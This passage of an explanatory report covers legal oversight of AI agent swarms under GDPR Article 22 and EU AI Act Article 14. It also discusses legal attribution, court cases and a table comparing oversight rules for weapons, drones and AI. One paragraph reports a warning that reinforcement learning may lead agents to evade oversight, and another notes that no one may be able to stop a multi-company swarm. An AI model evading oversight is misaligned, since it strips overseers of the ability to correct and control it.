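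Recruitment agents also come under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which applies to each decision. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. Where the law permits such a decision, they can usually demand that a person review it. Suppose a swarm assesses 10,000 applications an hour and 1% of applicants demand a review. If each review takes 15 minutes, every hour of the swarm's work creates 25 hours of work for people.

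### Can anyone "effectively" oversee many agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Act's approach to oversight suits systems built to run largely without people. This approach relies on a system having clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a distinct role for each organisation. All three conditions are harder to meet in an agent swarm, where agents may start unplanned helpers, a new teammate can change how the others behave, and several companies may supply the members.

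Nannini and colleagues argue for the narrower but stronger conclusion that a high-risk agent system cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, may lead agents to evade oversight. Under their argument, a provider might still comply if it records how its agents change and keeps the changes within known limits. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

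Neither analysis shows that Article 14 requires a person to follow every agent. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a good group display, random checks, alarms and a reliable way to stop all members might be enough. A provider would have trouble proving that they are, because the experiments on swarm supervision have not measured how often people notice members' wrong decisions.

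It is also unclear what counts as the "system." If one provider sells the whole swarm as a product, its stop function should work on every member. But if agents from five companies interact in an online market, each company can offer a working stop function for its own agents while nobody can stop the whole group. Every provider might then comply with Article 14 even though nobody oversees the interactions that cause harm.

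### The span of control of the person responsible

Only people and organisations can owe legal duties, so a company relies on people to keep its conduct lawful. In management, a span of control is the number of subordinates one person can properly direct. If an organisation makes one person responsible for 1,000 agents, that person may have a legal duty they cannot realistically fulfil.

Managers do not watch every employee either, and the law usually expects directors to take reasonable care, with systems that report serious problems to them, rather than to read every email. But a manager of 1,000 employees relies on team leaders who have legal duties of their own and can refuse an unlawful order, lose their jobs or face a court. If 125 coordinating agents replace the team leaders, none of the agents owes a duty to anyone, so the whole legal burden stays with the person at the top.

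Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call the wider problem a "legal attribution gap". Current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. They add that in law, too, it is enough that somebody could foresee the kind of harm, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents are unpredictable. In their view, a responsible director could not approve such agents without measures that limit their authority and let people revoke it.

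Courts are beginning to deal with these questions. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, partly over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case may help establish both what a company must do when its agents are too numerous to follow and who pays afterwards.

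Blycha and colleagues propose extending the responsible person's reach by registering every agent to an identified person or organisation and attaching legal rules that software checks each time the agent acts. People would thus make many judgements in advance, as they do when they set a swarm's budget or boundary. Blycha and colleagues list testing the proposal among the open questions. Checking each act could also miss a harm that arises only from many acts together, such as tacit price-fixing, unless somebody also writes rules for the group.

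### The rules compared

| Rule | What people must oversee | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Each attack, though states dispute whether that means a strike or a mission | Those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack, and their state |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | The weapon system and its use | Developers, senior reviewers, commanders and operators |
| UN expert group's elements (2026) | The weapon system, including components that operate together | Nobody yet, as the text is not binding |
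| US Part 107 | Each drone, or the whole show under a waiver | The pilot and the person named in the waiver |
| US Part 108 (2025 proposal) | The company's flights as a whole | The company, through its supervisor and coordinators |
| EU Regulation 2019/947 | The authorised operation | The operator and any designated pilot |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Each high-risk system | The provider, with the deployer assigning people to oversee it |
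| GDPR, Article 22 | Each serious decision made by software alone | The organisation responsible for the decision |
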